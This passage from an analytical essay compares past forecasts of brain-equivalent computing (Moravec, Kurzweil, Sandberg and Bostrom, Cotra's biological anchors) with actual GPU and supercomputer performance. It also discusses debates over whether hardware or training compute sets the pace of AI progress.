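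Moravec therefore predicted the date correctly but not the kind of machine. Commenting on his 1998 paper, the engineer Dan Clemmensen pointed out that it assumed a general-purpose computer, and suggested adding cheap reprogrammable chips to a desktop machine. Moravec agreed that special hardware, such as graphics hardware, sometimes helped, but thought the advantage might not last. Processors improved more slowly than he expected, and graphics chips made up the difference.

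Moravec's older forecast of 10^13 operations per second for $1,000 by 2030 shows the same split between graphics chips and processors. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a disputed 2008 price for graphics chips of 20 cents per billion FLOPS. At that price, 10^13 FLOPS cost $2,000, or about $1,100 in 1988 dollars, so graphics chips were close to the target two decades early. Processors need 10 million MIPS to meet it and probably still fall short. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) remembered the forecast as a $10,000 computer in forty years, which was even easier for graphics cards to meet.

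Kurzweil's forecasts were too high at every precision. In 2005 dollars, the RTX 5090 delivers about 8.5 × 10^13 32-bit FLOPS per $1,000, less than a hundredth of the 10^16 he expected around 2023. Even at 4 bits, it delivers about a seventh of what he expected. If graphics cards' 32-bit FLOPS per dollar keep growing by 33% a year, $1,000 will buy 10^16 FLOPS in about 2042, nearly twenty years later than he forecast.

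The slope was the main problem here too, since Kurzweil's curve assumed that growth would keep accelerating. His brain estimate also made the target harder to reach. With a more realistic firing rate, the estimate would have been about 2 × 10^14, which the RTX 5090 roughly matches at 16 bits. That lower target would make his year right, but it is not the target he used in his prediction.

AI chips can cost more than consumer cards for the same speed. An H100 sold for roughly $30,000 when it was new, so a trillion 16-bit operations per second cost about $30, compared with less than $10 on an RTX 5090. Buyers also pay for the H100's larger memory and its fast links to other chips.

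### How much precision a simulation needs

Low-precision speed counts towards a forecast only if the program can use it. Neural networks often can, and so can some scientific programs, which do most of the work in low precision and then correct the result. The HPL-MxP benchmark tests this approach on the same kind of problem as LINPACK. El Capitan scores 16.7 exaflops on it, 9.2 times its LINPACK score, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine gains only a factor of 3.6 because it has no special hardware for low-precision arithmetic, while another system gained a factor of 24.4.

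A brain emulation might be less tolerant of low precision. Sandberg and Bostrom's memory estimates allowed 8 bits for each variable in a model of the electrical activity within neurons. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so if these cover a range of 150 millivolts, each step is about 0.6 millivolts. If a neuron's voltage should rise by 10 millivolts in a hundredth of a second, and the program updates it 10,000 times a second, each update should add 0.1 millivolts. That is less than half a step, so the computer rounds the change to zero and the voltage never rises. Rounding up or down at random, with the right probabilities, can solve this problem but adds noise. It is an open question whether an emulation could tolerate that noise, and how many of the operations in the table above it could use.

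### Why programs run below the peak

LINPACK is an easy test for a large computer because it uses each number many times. Solving a system of n equations takes about 2n³/3 operations, half of them multiplications and half additions, on a table of n² numbers, or about 2n/3 operations per number. Virginia Tech's cluster solved 520,000 equations, so it did about 350,000 operations per number and could keep its processors busy while the next numbers arrived from memory.

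Many other programs use a number once or twice and then need another. The HPCG benchmark, which the Top500 organisers also publish, represents these. It solves equations in which nearly all the entries are zero, and each remaining entry takes part in only one multiplication and one addition per pass. LineShine has the highest score:

| Measure | LineShine's speed (petaflops) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
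| Theoretical peak | 2,736 | 100% |
| LINPACK | 2,198 | 80% |
| HPCG | 22 | 0.8% |

On HPCG, every listed computer runs at less than 1/45 of an exaflop. The ranking also differs from the one on LINPACK. El Capitan is four times as fast as Japan's older Fugaku on LINPACK but only 9% faster on HPCG.

The RTX 5090 has the same limitation. It can read about 1.8 trillion bytes per second from its memory, or 450 billion 32-bit numbers. If it does two operations on each, it runs at 0.9 teraflops, less than 1% of its peak.

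The number of cards needed for a brain simulation can depend on memory rather than speed. Sandberg and Bostrom's model of neurons and their pulses needs 10^18 FLOPS and 8,000 terabytes of memory. About 9,500 of these cards, costing $19 million at the launch price, have a combined peak of 10^18 FLOPS. But each card has only 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 250,000 cards, which cost $500 million.

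Reading that memory could take even more cards. A program that reads all the stored data 1,000 times a second needs about 4.5 million cards. One that reads a connection only when a signal arrives, about once a second on average, needs about 4,500 for this purpose, so memory size is again the limit. Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated this problem and suggested using many processors with their own memory instead of a few very powerful ones. They found that memory per dollar had grown tenfold every 4.8 years, while access time had taken 18.9 years to improve by the same factor.

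Exchanging data among many processors can also waste most of their speed. In a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, Moravec described trying to run a robot's mapping program in 1992 on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He arranged the program in half a dozen different ways, but communication delays kept it to about 40 MIPS, only twice the 20 MIPS of the workstation on his desk.

### How much the forecasts prove

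Five of the eleven forecasts in the scorecard came true, either fully or with a different machine from the one forecast, so the method may work about half the time.

The count is five out of nine, excluding the forecast that was already true and the one that is still open. Because the nine forecasts come from only four authors, they amount to far fewer than nine independent tests.

Some of these projections are the same forecast applied to machines at two different prices. Moravec's two dates from 1988 come from one trend and one estimate of the brain's computing power, and so do his two from 1998. Kurzweil's series includes Moravec's data.

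Errors in forecasts made at different times also depend on some of the same later events. Suppose progress is a random walk with independent yearly shocks, and two people predict the computing power of 2025, one in 1988 and the other in 1998. The shocks from 1998 to 2025 contribute to both errors, so the errors have a correlation of about 0.85 even if both people know the underlying growth rate exactly. The rise of graphics chips is one of these shared events, and it accounts for both of Moravec's successes with the $1,000 computer.

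Past projections are also hard to judge because people can choose the measure afterwards. The RTX 5090 is about 1,000 times faster in 4-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit arithmetic. If speed grows tenfold every five years, that difference equals 15 years of progress, enough to turn many misses into successes. A fair test needs a forecast that names the benchmark, precision, price and type of machine in advance. Sandberg and Bostrom's supercomputer line, which predicts LINPACK speed, comes closest to this, but after 18 years it was wrong by a factor of about 200 for the 500th machine.

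Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies is better evidence about extrapolation in general, although many of its forecasts also overlap. But its forecasts extend at most 20 years ahead, while Moravec's 1998 forecast extended about 30 years and the 2042 date is 34 years after the roadmap that included it.

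## What matching hardware says about machine intelligence

Moravec turned a date for matching hardware into a forecast of AI by assuming that programs improve about as fast as researchers get better machines. He based this assumption on the history of the field.

### Moravec's case that hardware sets the pace

AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. Moravec blamed this stagnation for thirty years of disappointing results. After 1990 the power available to a typical AI program roughly doubled each year, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to do things that earlier ones could not.

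His most detailed evidence comes from robot vision. At 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line on a mottled background. At 10 MIPS, it could follow complicated grey patches, which was enough to guide a cruise missile, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Extra speed also changed how programs worked. Good programs for reading printed text appeared in the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and relied on rules programmers wrote by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

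Chess was a useful comparison because computer companies had lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the slump. Chess programs went from hopeless in the 1950s to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec attributed this mostly to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore, along with a handful of good ideas. This supports his view that other fields lacked hardware, although chess is unusually well suited to fast searching.

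He also used IBM's Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, to check his brain estimate:

1. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second.
2. A chess program on an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position.
3. Deep Blue was therefore worth about 3 million MIPS at chess, or 1/30 of the 100 million MIPS that Moravec estimated for the brain.

Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, so he took the close match as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. The support is weak because he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If he had estimated the brain at 10^16 instructions per second, the fraction would have been about 1/3,000, which is just as believable for a brain that did not evolve to play chess. The computing power needed to win also depends on the program. *On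 AI and Compute* (2019) mentions that DeepMind's AlphaZero searches a smaller set of more promising moves than Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Deep Blue's speed was also specific to chess, and Moravec rated it at 1,000 MIPS for anything else.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson asked in 1998 whose computers were supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, funders could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the fastest computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show how fast those machines had been between 1960 and 1990.

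Moravec replied that only a few exceptional areas had access to supercomputers. Giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have given each of them 100 times as much, which he considered worth about seven years, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, the plan would still speed up progress, because the surviving laboratories would have ten times their old computing power even after the cut.

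Moravec then accepted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, and made a simple model to illustrate this. A researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, AI with full human performance needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The first three columns are his, and the last follows from them:

| Researchers | Computing power each (workstations) | Year when hardware is fast enough | Researcher-years by then |
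|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 140 |

Concentrating the computers on ten people brings the hardware date forward by six years but leaves less than 1% of the labour. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error, especially since many contributions depend on luck. (He forgot to spend the saved salaries on more computers, but that would move the dates by a year at most.)

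Hanson answered that the model lacked a production function, a formula for how many successful experiments a given number of researchers can do with given computers. If extra researchers were always as productive as the first ones, he noted, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough and then hire millions of people. His point applies to any forecast of AI from a crossing date, because such a forecast assumes that researchers will have done enough work by then for the software to be ready, and the chart doesn't measure that work.

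Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples were unrepresentative. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because they thought slow computers were holding those fields back. They chose problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which a faster processor does not supply. Moravec replied that human intuition needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the collection of that knowledge, Moravec said only that computing power was the main constraint "under current circumstances". He added that evolution had produced intelligence in at most 10^18 survival experiments, so engineers should manage with a feasible amount of trial and error.

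Later developments favour Moravec on this point. Faster hardware did help machines acquire knowledge, because language models learn from huge amounts of text and this training takes enormous computing power. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) adds that many of the successful methods of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, date back decades but became competitive only when researchers had more computing power. This shows that hardware matters, but it doesn't establish the brain's speed as the threshold.

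### Whether the brain's speed is the right target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2021 that the computing power needed for human-level AI depends on how much researchers know about building it, and falls as they learn more. Moravec's chart shows this requirement as a horizontal line, but Yudkowsky thought it slopes downward and that nobody knows how high it is or how steeply it falls.

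Yudkowsky compared computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains compute. For example, *On AI and Compute* puts AlphaZero at about the level of a blackbird, judging by the number of neurons in the bird's cortex. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, but as one reader replied, a blackbird copes with the real world and doesn't need millions of practice games to learn.

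The energy comparison goes too far, however, because more computing power lets researchers run larger programs and try more ideas, while a bigger power supply alone does neither. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, relied on this difference in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), where he treated an estimate of the necessary computation as a "soft upper bound". He reasoned that once developers can afford a brute-force method that would probably work, somebody is likely to build AI by that method or a cheaper one.

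Yudkowsky answered that the brute-force method might never work. He suspected that scaling up the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop bringing improvements at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-4 with modified designs and new training methods, so Karnofsky's view has held up better.

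Treating the hardware date as a bound also makes it easier to judge Moravec's older forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Karnofsky considered the forecast impressively good, since people usually assumed that AI was nowhere close and ignored it. A forecast that is ten or twenty years too early can still be more useful than ignoring AI.

But the delay between hardware and AI is also evidence about how much hardware matters. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) points out that if hardware matters much more than software, human-level AI should arrive at about the same time as human-level hardware. It counts hardware as human-level when it costs no more than a person paid $100 an hour, or $2.6 million over a computer's three-year life. Based on its own estimate of the brain's computing power, it gives a 30% chance that such hardware already existed.

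With Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOPS for the brain, the chance is much higher. At a price of $2.6 million, that speed requires about 4 × 10^8 FLOPS per dollar, and AI Impacts estimated that cheap hardware in 2017 provided between 3 × 10^8 and 3 × 10^10. Human-level hardware therefore probably existed by 2017, even though human-level AI did not.

### The computation needed for training

Part of the delay comes from training. Moravec expected factories to train robots' programs on supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer in each robot, and then copy the results. But the date he projected was for the computer that runs the finished program.

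In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked when a developer could afford to *train* a transformative model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution if many copies were running. Training is a fixed amount of work, so she measured it in total floating-point operations (FLOP) rather than operations per second.

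Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. These are the figures that Epoch AI gives for training with the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
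| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The neural network anchors assume a model that does about as many operations as a brain while processing the same amount of data. The horizon is how much data it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model, and it ranges from about a second's worth to years' worth. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

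At 10^15 FLOPS, a brain does about 10^24 operations in 32 years. Cotra's estimate for a lifetime is 10,000 times higher, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low estimate would also have implied that existing programs, such as DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, already had a good chance of being transformative.

If training lasts 100 days, a developer needs about 10^21 FLOPS to reach the lifetime estimate, a million times Carlsmith's best guess for running a brain. If computing per dollar rises tenfold every 5.6 years, a fixed budget will buy that speed 34 years after it can buy the brain's speed. For the medium-horizon estimate, the delay is 70 years.

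Money can make up for much of this. A developer with $1 billion can buy a million times as much computing power as Moravec's $1,000 would, which cancels the 34-year delay. Cotra also assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years. Under these assumptions, the training a developer can afford grows about 2.5-fold a year until the limits take effect, which shortens the 70-year delay to 32 years.

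The resulting median date for transformative AI was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, with an 8% chance of it arriving before 2030. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra raised the chance by 2030 to 15%.

#### What the retrospectives found

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander checked Cotra's forecast. Her assumptions about spending and prices had been close, but algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, rather than the 1.3 times she had assumed. She had based that estimate mainly on a study of image recognition, where progress was slower than in leading AI models, and had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the forecast. The computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

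Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude less than the medium-horizon estimate. Closing that gap takes 21 years at the expected rate, reaching the target in 2041, but only 11 years at the measured rate, reaching it in 2031.

*Takeoff speeds update* (2025) applied similar corrections to a later model by Tom Davidson, in which AI systems also speed up AI research. In the original model, AI automates the whole economy in about 2040. Correcting for faster growth moved this date to late 2034, and adding the second correction moved it to late 2028, although the post's average across scenarios is 2030. The second correction is less certain because it rests on a rough estimate that 2024 AI systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks.

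Alexander concluded that Cotra's method had mostly worked and that the wrong date came from one bad input. He argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the date. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disagrees, arguing that averaging several estimates helps only if each has some connection to the truth, and that the evolution anchor, which mostly counts the brains of tiny worms, has none.

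That defence is correct about the date, but it also shows how little the forecast depends on the brain estimate. At the measured growth rate, a tenfold error in that estimate moves the date by about a year. With a fixed budget and computing per dollar rising tenfold every 5.6 years, the same error moves it by 5.6 years. The forecast now depends mainly on how fast AI developers increase spending and improve algorithms. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its dates on the length of the coding tasks AI can do and does not use a brain estimate. In 2026, one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

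### Current models compared with the brain

The computation a language model uses to write text is fairly easy to estimate from its size. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses for a given token.

The difficulty is that OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, its main model of 2025. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* quotes a guess of about 100 billion active parameters, but this comes from a chatbot. The table therefore includes models 10 and 100 times as large, which also allows for growth since 2025:

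| Active parameters | FLOPS at 5 tokens per second | FLOPS at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10^11 (guess for GPT-5) | 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 |
| 10^12 | 10^13 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 10^13 | 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 |

At 100 tokens per second, roughly 20 times the speed at which people read, a model of GPT-5's supposed size uses a fifth of the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's best guess and 1/50,000 of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for neurons and their pulses. Even a model 100 times as large would use about twice Carlsmith's best guess. These figures leave out the extra computation needed to keep track of a long text, which can be substantial.

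With computation on this scale, AI now does difficult professional work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI can often complete very large software projects when the results are easy to check. Alexander writes that by early 2026, in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, AI was progressing through tasks that take people hours and was close to tasks that take a day.

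A computer probably doesn't need a whole brain's speed to do much of what skilled people do. This is consistent with Carlsmith's estimate, which was not a minimum. It also supports Yudkowsky's claim that AI could need less computation than a brain.

The comparison does not show that the brain estimates are too high. A brain also controls a body, interprets what it sees and hears, and keeps learning, while a model writing text does only part of this. Nobody knows what share of a programmer's brain is needed for programming, so we have no fair figure to compare with the model's. Operations per second also don't measure how long a computation runs. Current models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which can improve the answer and raise the total computation without changing the speed.

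The comparison is reversed for training. According to the same chatbot answer, Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-5 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 50 times what a brain does in 32 years at 10^15 FLOPS. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same training would have taken about 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is Cotra's lifetime estimate. GPT-5 did not have the impact of an Industrial Revolution, so she was probably right to give that anchor little weight.

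The difference between training and running a model also helps explain why AI did not arrive when computers first became as fast as a brain. Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, had about 50 times the speed that GPT-5 seems to need to write 100 tokens per second, but training GPT-5 on it would have taken about 1,500 years.
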